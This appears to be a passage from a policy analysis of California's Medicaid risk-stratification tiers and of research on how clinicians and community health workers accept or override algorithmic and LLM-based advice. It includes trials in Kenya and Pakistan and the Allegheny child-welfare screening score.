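| Behavioural adverse events | Overdose, self-harm, psychiatric admission | 1% | 0.5% |
| Physical underutilisation | No primary care visit after a hospital visit, too little diabetes medicine, no chlamydia test | 31% | 6.7% |
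| Behavioural underutilisation | No visit for a known mental health condition, gaps in antidepressants | 7% | 1.6% |
| Social risk | Housing instability | 3% | 0.5% |

A member's overall tier is the highest tier that any of these models assigns, because averaging could hide a serious problem in one area behind good results in the others. The exception is the pregnancy models, whose results go to the plan separately and do not change a woman's overall tier.

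Denise could qualify through underuse of her insulin. An adult with a diabetes diagnosis who has filled a prescription for it counts as an underuser if her medicine covers less than 80% of the following year. DHCS is less likely to detect her housing instability, because it relies on diagnosis codes and on addresses such as shelters, and her sister's flat is an ordinary address.

About four-fifths of the high-risk adults are in the tier at least partly because of predicted underutilisation. This approach deliberately departs from tools that look for expensive patients, and it suits community health workers, who can book a missed appointment more easily than prevent a hospital admission. But the predicted outcomes vary enormously in seriousness. A 20-year-old woman who goes a year without a chlamydia test counts as much as a man who dies. An adult with no claims for two years also counts if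 they have none in the third, although some of these people are well. Many members on a worker's "high-risk" list are therefore likely to be surprised by the call.

### Dividing up the 10%

DHCS limited the high-risk tier to about 10% of members because it judged that plans could manage that many. The limit applies statewide, so an individual plan may have more or less than 10% (DHCS, *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary*, 2025). The pregnancy models have a looser target of about 27% of pregnancies because plans must already assess every pregnant member.

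The department compared three ways of dividing the places among the models. An equal-share rule would flag the same percentage of members with each model, which is easy to explain but gives a rare outcome as many places as a common one. An equal-recall rule would flag the same proportion of the people who go on to have each type of outcome, a proportion known as recall. A maximum-recall rule would divide the places to flag the most such people overall.

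DHCS chose to give every model the same recall. Its software starts with a target recall, say 20%, and finds the threshold at which each model reaches it. If those thresholds together flag more than 10% of members, the software lowers the target and recalculates the thresholds. Physical underutilisation is so common that identifying a fifth of cases fills most of the 10%, which is why it dominates the table.

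The options differed little in accuracy. For adults, recall was 21.6% with equal shares, 22.6% with equal recall and 23.3% with maximum recall, and the number flagged per event was 2.01, 1.75 and 1.80, respectively. Recall for subgroups differed more. DHCS wanted each group's recall to be within a relative 20% of the state average. With equal shares, the tier included 13% of Spanish speakers and 11% of Asian members who had an outcome, compared with 22% of all adults. Maximum recall raised those figures to 16% and 15%, still below DHCS's range. With equal recall, only new enrollees were below the range, probably because the models had little history for them.

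This success depends largely on which outcomes the test included. DHCS acknowledges that Spanish-speaking and Asian members more often enter the tier because of underutilisation. The separate models still do worse at predicting emergencies for Spanish speakers. When each model flagged its top 5% of members, the behavioural adverse events model flagged 49% of Spanish speakers who had such an event, compared with 71% of English speakers. For housing instability, the figures were 43% and 70%. The final thresholds are different, so the exact gaps will be too, but the tier can pass the overall test for a group because it identifies members who miss check-ups, even if it misses more of the group's psychiatric admissions. A plan should ask for recall by group within each domain.

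Two other judgements are open to question. Among children, recall was 19% for boys and 24% overall, just outside the limit. DHCS accepted this because one outcome, a missed chlamydia test, applies only to girls. That outcome explains the gap, but it also gave girls extra places. In the pregnancy models, recall for Spanish speakers came close to the lower limit, and the advisers pointed out that Hispanic people often have better health than their incomes would predict. Lower average risk may explain why a model misses more of them, but the misses are just as serious, because recall counts only women who did have a complication. Only the maximum-recall option kept every group clear of the lower limit, but DHCS preferred to use the same rule as for adults and to give more weight to the months after birth.

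The models also use race, ethnicity, age, sex and disability as inputs. Plans should therefore include RSST when they list their decision tools under the federal discrimination rule, even though the state built it.

### What the figures mean for 100,000 adults

If the tier flags 10,000 of 100,000 adults, and there is one outcome for every 1.75 adults flagged, about 5,700 of those flagged will have an outcome (10,000 ÷ 1.75). If they make up 23% of all adults who have one, the total is about 24,800 (5,700 ÷ 0.23).

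| | Has an outcome within a year | Has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 5,700 | 4,300 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 19,100 | 70,900 | 90,000 |
| Total | 24,800 | 75,200 | 100,000 |

The tier does much better than chance, since 10,000 adults picked at random would include about 2,500 with an outcome. Yet it misses about 19,100 people, more than three times as many as it finds. Most of these misses are due to the cap, since even a perfect model that could flag only 10,000 people would find no more than 40% of the 24,800. Workers have no reason to assume that members labeled "not high-risk" are fine, because about one in five members outside the tier will also have an outcome.

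The true number missed is probably higher. DHCS's tables show that 31% of adults had a physical underutilisation outcome, which is more than the 25% with *any* outcome in the calculation above. If at least 30,600 of the 100,000 have an outcome, more than 20,000 of them must fall outside the tier, even if every flagged member has one.

The 1.75 does not fit the other results either. DHCS reports that 629,247 of the high-risk adults would not have counted as high-risk under its existing policy, and that 87–94% of such members went on to have an outcome. Even at 87%, the members of this group who had an outcome would make up about 62% of the whole tier, but a ratio of 1.75 implies that only 57% of the tier had one. The tier may therefore include a higher share of people who go on to have an outcome than the headline figure suggests, while also missing more of them. DHCS should reconcile these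 numbers before plans or researchers rely on them.

California's figure of 1.75 comes from comparing past predictions with what later happened, and the calculation didn't involve treating anyone. The figure would be the same even if phoning every flagged member had no effect. The state's documents call it a "number needed to treat", and the glossary wrongly defines it as the number of members a plan must flag to *prevent* one adverse event.

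To estimate benefit, DHCS would need to know how many outcomes the calls prevent. If they prevented one in twenty of the 5,700, or 285, the real number needed to treat would be 10,000 ÷ 285, or about 35. The 1.75 measures how well a model predicts, while the 8.3 that Basu and colleagues simulated for SARSA measures how much a change in care might help, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that California's tool was nearly five times as effective.

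### Who advised the state, and what the data leave out

DHCS had more outside advice than most software buyers could get. Six academics, led by the biostatistician Maya Petersen of the University of California, Berkeley, guided the technical work. A scientific council had members from plans, health systems, care management and universities, and a separate advisory group included counties and consumer organisations. The department does not list community health workers as a group among those it consulted, although they will make many of the calls.

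Four large plans also checked the tiers of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk members from January 2023 against their own risk assessments and care management records, and told DHCS where they agreed with the tiers and where they did not. This check was useful because assessments contain facts that claims lack. But DHCS gives no figure for how often the tiers matched the plans' judgement, and an outsider cannot tell which was right when they differed.

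The models use only claims and enrolment records, not clinical notes. They also lack Medicare claims, so DHCS gives no underutilisation score to people with both Medicare and Medicaid, who make up 17% of the adults. Otherwise the score would count care that Medicare paid for as care that never happened.

Late claims can cause the same mistake for everyone else. When DHCS reran the January 2023 predictions with an extra year of claims, the adult behavioural underutilisation results matched the original ones only 87.6% of the time. The department attributes this mainly to mental health claims that arrive late. Denise might therefore get a call about missing counselling sessions she had in fact attended. Workers can avoid an awkward start by asking what care she has had before telling her what she has missed.

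The thresholds also need attention. The January 2023 thresholds would have put 12.1% of adults in the high-risk tier by December 2024, largely because more adults appeared to be missing care. DHCS raised the high-risk threshold to bring the figure back to about 10%, then fixed it there. DHCS made this change because of plans' capacity, and it does not show whether those members' needs had changed. The medium-rising threshold is a placeholder for now, so plans should not tie services to it.

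### What plans must do from January 2027

DHCS originally expected to require an assessment of every high-risk member, starting no earlier than July 2026. *CalAIM* (2026), the July edition of its policy guide, sets a later date and a more flexible requirement. Plans must contact high-risk members and "engage" them, which means two-way communication, health education, help finding services, or an assessment where appropriate. Members can decline.

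DHCS's *Submission Instructions for PHM Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST) Implementation Plans* (2026) required each plan to explain its preparations by 25 September 2026. In 2027, plans will have no fixed deadline for working through the January list and the monthly updates, although DHCS may set milestones. From the second year, they must reach newly flagged members within 45 days of each month's release. After a plan has engaged a member, it does not have to repeat the outreach for 12 months unless the member's health changes or a different model flags them.

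The monthly updates create a loophole. During the first year, a plan does not have to contact a member who leaves the high-risk tier before anyone has reached them, and the guide's wording suggests that this rule will continue after that. If DHCS releases a list on 1 February 2028, the plan has until 17 March to reach Denise, but a new list will arrive around the beginning of March. If she is no longer on it, the plan does not have to contact her. A slow plan would therefore have fewer people to contact than a prompt one. DHCS could discourage delay by publishing how many members left each plan's list before anyone contacted them.

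Even plans that act promptly will have difficulty reaching members. In the Detroit trial of community health workers, staff contacted only about a fifth of the members assigned to them. The California guide tells plans to search every available source for contact details and to use the method a member prefers, such as a call, a text or a visit from a community health worker. It also lists circumstances that excuse a plan from further outreach: the plan has tried all the contact details in the past three months, the plan has met the need that RSST identified, and the member has declined. But the guide does not make clear whether one of these is enough, so plans need DHCS to clarify when they may stop trying to reach a member who never responds.

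The tier is only a minimum, so plans may add members using their own models, clinical data or required assessments, and they should work with providers who exercise clinical judgement. They may not use the tiers to ration services. For example, a plan cannot reserve mental health care for members RSST rates as high-risk for behavioural problems. If a worker meets Denise's sister and realises that she needs help too, the worker should not refuse it because the sister's tier is low.

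That protection is important because a monthly list with a deadline will take up time that workers could spend on other members. A supervisor whose team has 300 flagged members to reach by 17 March may tell staff to leave everyone else until April. No one would have denied the other members a service, but a tier meant to set the minimum group to reach would in practice have limited whom workers help. Plans can watch for this by counting how many people outside the tier their workers help each month.

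In 2027, DHCS will review the plans' preparations and may demand corrective action from any that cannot receive the data or lack the staff to act on it. After January 2028, it will begin monitoring how plans carry out the policy. DHCS encourages plans to track how many members decline, by race and ethnicity, and how often a contact leads to a service. Neither measure would show whether members' health improved, and so far the department has set out no trial or comparison group that could.

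### What the worker still has to decide

The monthly file gives each member's tier in every model and domain, plus an overall tier, but not the reasons for them. A worker might learn that Denise is high-risk for physical underutilisation without learning whether she has missed insulin, dental care or a doctor's visit. The state's online member record can help narrow down the reason, but talking to her will usually do so faster.

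The state's detailed rules largely stop at the point where the worker has to choose what to do. DHCS's *CalAIM Policy Into Action* (2025) offers plan staff suggestions for acting on the data, organised by benefit and by the type of employee most likely to use them. In its policy guide, DHCS asks plans to match their help to members' needs. Neither document sets standards for software that recommends the next step. A plan could receive Denise's tier from a model with published error rates and subgroup tests, then use a recommender that has neither to suggest what the worker should do for her.

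The bias law may not fill this gap, because it covers algorithms for "member risk assessment". A plan's own risk model would seem to fall under it. Software that ranks housing help against diabetes support probably would not, unless it also scores risk, as HACO does. Without a new law, DHCS could find out which plans use such tools by adding a question to the implementation plans it already collects. It could also ask what each tool predicts, how often it is wrong and for whom, as it published for RSST.

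The tiers can still influence the next step indirectly. If Denise already has a care manager, the plan may count that as adequate engagement only if the help addresses the risk RSST identified. A primary care visit is not enough for someone flagged because of missed mental health care. If the plan also uses a recommender like SARSA, which chose mental health support in only 4% of cases, and it proposes diabetes support, a worker who follows the recommendation could leave the plan short of the state's requirement. Plans need to tell workers what to do when the two systems disagree, and a sensible default is to ask Denise about both needs.

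### Washington's cost-based score

Washington state uses an algorithm for a narrower purpose, to help decide who can join its health home programme, which coordinates care for people with chronic conditions. The Washington Administrative Code requires applicants to have at least one chronic condition and a risk score of 1.5 or more. The score usually comes from a state system called PRISM. The programme started in 2013 and was still running in March 2026, according to the federal *Medicaid Health Home State Profile* (2026). The Washington State Health Care Authority (2025) confirmed that the threshold would stay the same when a related Medicare project ended.

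The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 182-557-0100* (2023) defines the score as a measure of a person's expected health care costs over the next 12 months. California's law discourages that approach in its programme. Someone who avoids doctors may have low expected costs and fail to qualify in Washington, while California's underutilisation models are designed to identify such people. A low-tier member in California can still receive any service they otherwise qualify for, whereas a score below the threshold in Washington can keep a person out of the programme.

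Washington's narrower approach makes it clearer what a high score leads to. Denise would get a named service there if she scored 1.6, while a high tier in California guarantees her only an attempt at contact. Molina Healthcare's *Health Homes*, a page from one of Washington's plans, explains that eligible members are enrolled automatically, can opt out, and meet a local care coordinator in person. Under the state's administrative code, *WAC 182-557-0050*, the coordinator assesses how ready the person is to manage their own health and arranges help to suit their needs.

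## Whether clinicians follow or override algorithmic advice

A tier or a recommendation changes a member's care only if a worker acts on it. The best evidence on how health staff respond to this advice comes from physicians and from clinical officers, who in Kenya train for a three-year diploma and treat patients independently. They rely on the advice too much in some cases and too little in others, sometimes with the same tool.

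### When researchers make the advice wrong

Researchers can measure over-reliance most directly by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

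Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the other half were unaffected, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. The drop was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

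The trial had no group working without ChatGPT. Some of the gap therefore reflects how much good advice helped the comparison group, and the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse for physicians than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

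*Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy sharply at every level of experience, from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced radiologists.

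Physicians can also underuse a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, so the physicians with access to it must have ignored, or never asked for, a lot of useful advice.

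### Clinics and newborn units in Kenya

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested two versions of a tool called AI Consult, both using GPT-4o. In the first, clinical officers had to click a button to ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 patient episodes between February and October 2024, although use rose from 4% to 47% over that period. The researchers warn that a tool that gives advice only on request will not reach overconfident clinicians.

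In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had requested a full review from the tool. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice they had requested in 62% of these consultations, made minor changes in 24% and major changes in 13%.

The reviewers judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. Harmful advice reached the final notes in 58% of these cases, whereas clinicians changed their notes in 38% of all consultations. This may be because a named drug, even the wrong one, is easier to act on than sound advice to take a fuller history. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed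 as a result. In 118 consultations, the tool's advice reduced a risk already present in the clinician's notes.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks each stage of a consultation automatically. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it alone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared a total of 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the alerts but did not show them.

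At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

After this push, physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in its users' notes. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been a statistically uncertain 4%. The tool evidently needed active management to have much effect. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

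A newborn care tool in western Kenya requires staff to acknowledge, modify or reject every recommendation, and logs what they do. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) had specialists review its recommendations in 118 scenarios. The specialists rated 75% correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect. In a survey of 33 staff, 92% called the tool useful. But the researchers did not assess whether staff accepted the recommendations, so the study does not show how many of the incorrect ones staff would have caught.

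### Acceptance, correctness and outcomes

A randomised trial of the second version of Penda's tool measured how often staff accepted its advice, how often they were right to do so, and whether patients ended up better off. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025.

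| Question | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did clinicians accept the advice? | 1,000 red alerts | 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |
| Was their response right? | An expert panel's view of the same 1,000 responses | 28.4% justified, 71.6% not justified |
| Did patients do better? | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without it |

The acceptance rate is 20% counting only full acceptance and 77% including partial acceptance. Neither figure shows how well clinicians responded. The panel considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet judged most of the responses unjustified. Clinicians ignored 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses were full or partial acceptances. In many of these cases, clinicians probably fixed one problem that the alert raised and left another. A dashboard that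 recorded all of them as "accepted" would have hidden most of the unjustified responses.

Clinicians with the tool had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan in their notes. But the trial found no clear improvement in patients' outcomes, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but only 9% of those in the other group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily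 have missed a smaller benefit.

Michigan Public (2026) reported a case that might be an example of such a benefit. A clinical officer named Njeri said the tool helped her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, but a single case cannot show how often the tool helps or misleads clinicians.

### Medication alerts and ranked suggestions

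Concern about overrides began with prescribing software, which interrupts clinicians to warn of allergies or drug interactions. Studies since the early 2000s have repeatedly found that clinicians override most of these warnings. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) treats the resulting alert fatigue as a form of under-reliance. But many overrides are sensible, such as when the prescriber already knows about the interaction and plans to monitor it.

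In Penda's recent trial, clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of the red alerts reviewed. Alert fatigue is still a risk. In early tests, clinicians began to ignore the tool when it interrupted them too often, so Penda reserved pop-ups for serious problems.

A Medicaid plan should not expect override rates for alerts to predict how workers will treat a recommender. An alert appears after the clinician has made a decision. Dismissing it leaves that decision in place, and the software can check whether the clinician later changed it. A recommender usually offers its suggestion before the worker has recorded a choice. If the worker then chooses the same action, the log shows an acceptance, whether the suggestion persuaded them or they never looked at it.

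Counting every match between staff choices and recommendations as acceptance can inflate the acceptance rate considerably. In Waymark's simulation, SARSA recommended chronic condition support in 54% of cases and staff chose it in 36%. If these choices were unrelated, both would still select chronic condition support in 0.54 × 0.36, or about 19%, of cases. Matches on mental health, housing and food support bring the total to about 21%. A team that never opened the software would seem to accept about a fifth of its recommendations, and probably more, since staff choices and software recommendations depend on some of the same facts.

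### What pushes reliance up or down

Penda first considered checking decisions only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, when advice was of little use. Penda therefore moved the checks to the moment a clinician finishes a section of the record, and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

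Earlier advice risks shaping a clinician's thinking before they have formed a view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while physicians were still questioning the patient and found a sign of over-reliance. A suggestion on the morning of a visit gives a community health worker time to use it, but it may also narrow what they ask.

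The evidence so far is mixed on whether written explanations help clinicians check advice. That is the hope behind *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of different explanation formats in radiology. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

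The newborn care tool shows how even an accurate explanation can mislead. It linked each recommendation to the national guideline, and 113 of the 118 citations were correct. But 30 recommendations were not fully correct, so at least 25 of these had a correct citation. A nurse who followed one of those links would have found a real guideline that supported the advice in general, even though the advice was incomplete or wrong for that baby.

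Showing clinicians how far to trust each recommendation may work better than giving them a rationale. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The result is encouraging, but inserted errors may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes they would make themselves. Adding more models also would not catch information missing from the record, such as Denise's Friday deadline.

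None of these trials varied how busy clinicians were, so the effect of workload is largely an inference. A hurried person will tend to take whichever option requires less effort, which usually means dismissing a pop-up but accepting a next step that a recommender has already filled in. The same heavy caseload could therefore lead people to rely too little on one tool and too much on another.

**Accountability.** Its effect depends on what people have to answer for. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a physician who can quickly confirm an AI diagnosis or spend longer making their own. The physician chooses independent work if their share of the cost of an error exceeds:

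extra effort ÷ (cost of an error × gain in accuracy from independent work)

With Xiao's example values, this is 60 ÷ (2,000 × 0.05), or 0.6. A physician who bears more than 60% of the loss will therefore diagnose independently. The model contains no behavioural data and assumes that independent work is more accurate. If the software is more accurate than the physician working alone, as it was in the 2024 trial, liability gives the physician no reason to work without it.

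Penda instead held clinicians accountable for unresolved alerts, and most clinicians resolved more of them. However, the clinicians with the highest rates of unresolved alerts left even more unresolved towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. Whether accountability encourages people to check advice or simply comply with it can depend on whether they answer for bad outcomes or for departing from the advice.

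Reliance also changes as people get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of advice into its effect on first use and the effect of growing accustomed to it. For example, if a tool at first prevents five errors per 100 decisions, but habit later leads users to miss three that they would otherwise have caught, the lasting benefit is two. They also define a "skilling effect", the difference in performance between people whose tool has been taken away and people who never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed addressed such changes.

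At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, but did not fall in the comparison group. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to word their notes in ways that trigger fewer alerts. Measuring their work without the tool would help show which happened.

The studies conflict partly because they presented different amounts of wrong advice. The Pakistani physicians saw errors in half of their cases, whereas the expert panel in the Kenyan trial judged only 4.2% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. If each error lowered a score by 28 points, as in Pakistan, a 4.2% error rate would lower the average score by only about 1.2 points. At that rate, ignoring good advice could easily do more damage than following bad advice. But people who seldom see errors may stop looking for them, so each error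 could do more damage.

### What carries over to care management

The diagnostic experiments depend on known correct answers, which can be hard to establish even for ordinary clinic visits. When two physicians rated the same Penda notes, they agreed only modestly on whether there was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Experts would probably find it harder to agree on whether Denise needs help with housing or diabetes first, especially since her own preference should affect the answer.

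Feedback is also much slower in care management. A biopsy can reveal a radiologist's error, and the Kenyan researchers followed patients for 14 days. If a worker overrides the recommender to help Denise with housing and she goes to the emergency department three months later, the worker may never hear about it, let alone learn whether diabetes support would have prevented the visit.

Workers will therefore tend to judge a recommender by the faults they can see, such as a disconnected phone number or a food bank that has closed. Studies cited by Wang and Baiocchi found that early mistakes can make people sceptical of an algorithm's later advice. The radiologists' experience suggests that early correct advice can also make people trust later mistakes, since they relied heavily on wrong suggestions after receiving ten correct ones. A recommender with an accurate list of local services could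 therefore earn workers' trust even if it ranks members' needs badly.

These effects are unlikely to be the same size among workers with different training, tasks and tools. Even so, training staff to question AI probably does not reliably protect them from wrong advice, and managers can probably raise acceptance substantially by coaching staff and comparing them with colleagues.

Penda had some grounds for encouraging clinicians to respond to its alerts. Its staff had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. The independent physicians also found treatment errors in 68% of visits with an unresolved red alert about treatment, compared with 34% when the final signal was green. For the choice of tests, the colour made no clear difference. A plan that coached its workers to follow a recommender like SARSA would have no comparable evidence that they should, and even if its acceptance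 rate doubled, it would not know whether members were better off.

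## What community health workers and coordinators do with algorithmic advice

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published how often Medicaid community health workers or care coordinators accept or override an algorithm's recommendations. Waymark's recommender papers could not report this because no worker saw the recommendations. Patel's undated Waymark slides, *AI Designed with—and for—Medicaid Care Teams*, list a "next-best-action" model among the company's tools and describe frontline staff leading decisions about what information to show. The slides also name care teams' trust in the models as a challenge, but give no acceptance rate.

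The Seattle-area field study also reveals little about whether staff would trust either ranking, because they did not know which one had produced their list. Some plans may have unpublished figures on this. Medicaid plans already use AI to sort members by risk, but *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found minimal public documentation of their methods.

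To predict how its staff will react, a plan therefore has to look at how people in similar jobs have reacted, starting with care managers who receive lists of high-risk patients from an insurer.

### Out-of-date claims and missing social facts

Nong and Adler-Milstein (2021), in *Socially situated risk*, interviewed 19 administrators at 13 physician organisations in Michigan about insurers' care management programmes. In the programme that prompted the study, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan used claims to calculate a risk score for people in its Medicare Advantage plans. It sent the organisations lists of eligible patients, and staff contacted the patients to enrol them.

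The administrators thought such lists included many of the wrong people. The claims data came quarterly, so a patient could qualify because of a hospital stay for a problem that had already been resolved. One administrator described calling a patient who turned out to be on the golf course. The lists also missed people who had lost a caregiver or had no transport, because claims don't record either. A similar list might not yet show that Denise started insulin last month.

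Staff checked and edited these lists before anyone made a call, which took a lot of time. Some organisations added their own risk scores, using clinical records and hospital notification feeds. Others let clinicians change the result. One administrator gave the example of a physician or care manager who knows that a "low-risk" patient has just lost their spouse, and moves that patient to high risk. This is a rare published description of care managers overriding a risk tier, but it is one administrator's account, with no count of overrides.

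One complaint was that physicians could not at first add a patient who was missing from the list. An override button would not have solved this, because it only lets workers reject what is on the screen. Staff need a separate way to put forward members the software leaves out, as California's policy allows.

The administrators may have overestimated how much clinicians would improve on the algorithms' choices. One said that physicians' knowledge "surpasses all of the algorithms" the organisation had used, but Nong and Adler-Milstein did not test this. They cite earlier work in which human review gave providers more confidence in risk lists, which matters when a programme depends on busy practices, but this does not show that the lists became more accurate. The doctors studied by Obermeyer and colleagues also had discretion, but it did little to correct a biased score.

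The interviews date from 2017–18 and did not include the care managers who made the calls. The researchers also did not compare outcomes for patients chosen by staff with outcomes for those chosen by the algorithm. A plan could make that comparison by having staff and the algorithm each nominate members, then randomising outreach among the people whom only one of them had picked. If outreach prevented more hospital visits among the staff's nominees, the plan would have a good reason to give staff more say.

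### Software that prompts the worker

Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026) describes software from Akido Labs that guides community health workers in California during visits to people living on the street. The worker carries a tablet or laptop, and the software suggests questions and fills in a record during the conversation. A physician reviews the record, then orders treatment and decides on the next step. The programme operates in Los Angeles and Kern County under California's Medicaid reforms, and in February its partners planned to start in the San Francisco Bay Area in March.

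The published results come from Matt Siegler, an Akido executive, who reported that 65% of patients see a provider on the day they enrol, that over 67% stay in care, and that providers see 2.5 to 3 times as many patients as before. These company figures have no comparison group. They measure access to care, a serious problem for people without homes, but not how often workers departed from the prompts or physicians disagreed with the record.

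The productivity gain may also affect how well the review works. If a physician sees three times as many patients in the same hours, each patient gets a third as much of the physician's time. Some of that reduction is harmless because the worker has already gathered the history, but a physician with a queue of neatly completed records may check each one less carefully.

Even a careful physician can review only what is in the record. Suppose Denise were on the programme, and the software prompted the worker to ask about her blood sugar but not about where she keeps her insulin. If the worker asked only the prompted questions, the physician would see a history that looked complete. The most useful thing a worker does beyond following the software may be to ask an extra question, which a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would not capture.

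Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) describes HEP Assist, a call centre in Ethiopia that the organisation built with the health ministry. A community health worker with a difficult case phones a clinical supervisor, who consults an AI tool trained on the ministry's protocols and talks the worker through the decision. Over 650 workers had used it by March 2026, and the organisation reports that 90% of some 6,700 consultations ended in a resolution. A resolution means that the worker got the guidance they asked for, so the figure doesn't measure whether the guidance was correct or whether the worker followed it.

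Last Mile Health now wants to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 workers, who would no longer need to go through a call agent. This would make help faster and cheaper, but there would be no agent to notice a bad answer before it reaches the worker, so results from the call centre may not apply to the new version.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

The best field evidence on whether staff notice an algorithm's errors comes from a child welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Like care coordinators, they work from incomplete accounts, have to judge what may happen to someone, and cannot send help to everyone.

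Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The software uses county records to predict whether the authorities will later place a child outside the home and whether someone will report the family again. It calculates both scores for every child in the case and shows the highest. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The screener then needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

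Some time after launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs. For example, live database queries sometimes returned a zero when the true count was higher. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change whether a case got the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared what screeners did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong.

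Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging because the errors arose in daily work, whereas the trials with physicians mostly used errors that researchers had inserted.

If a hypothetical team follows 80% of sound recommendations and 80% of unsound ones, its overrides do not separate good advice from bad. A second team that follows 80% of the sound ones but only 50% of the unsound ones is adding some useful judgement, although it still accepts half of the bad advice. The Allegheny screeners resembled the second team, but they did not catch every error. A wrong score also does not always lead to a wrong decision about whether to investigate.

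The screeners probably did well because they had information besides the score. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the records. A screener who read about several earlier reports could judge the case more worrying than its score of 6 suggested, without suspecting a software fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that trusting a score is different from acting on it. The county does not expect screeners to follow the score every time, because recent investigations and available staff matter too. Similarly, a worker may accept that Denise has a high risk of a diabetic emergency and still spend the first visit on housing. A supervisor would be wrong to count this as distrust of the software.

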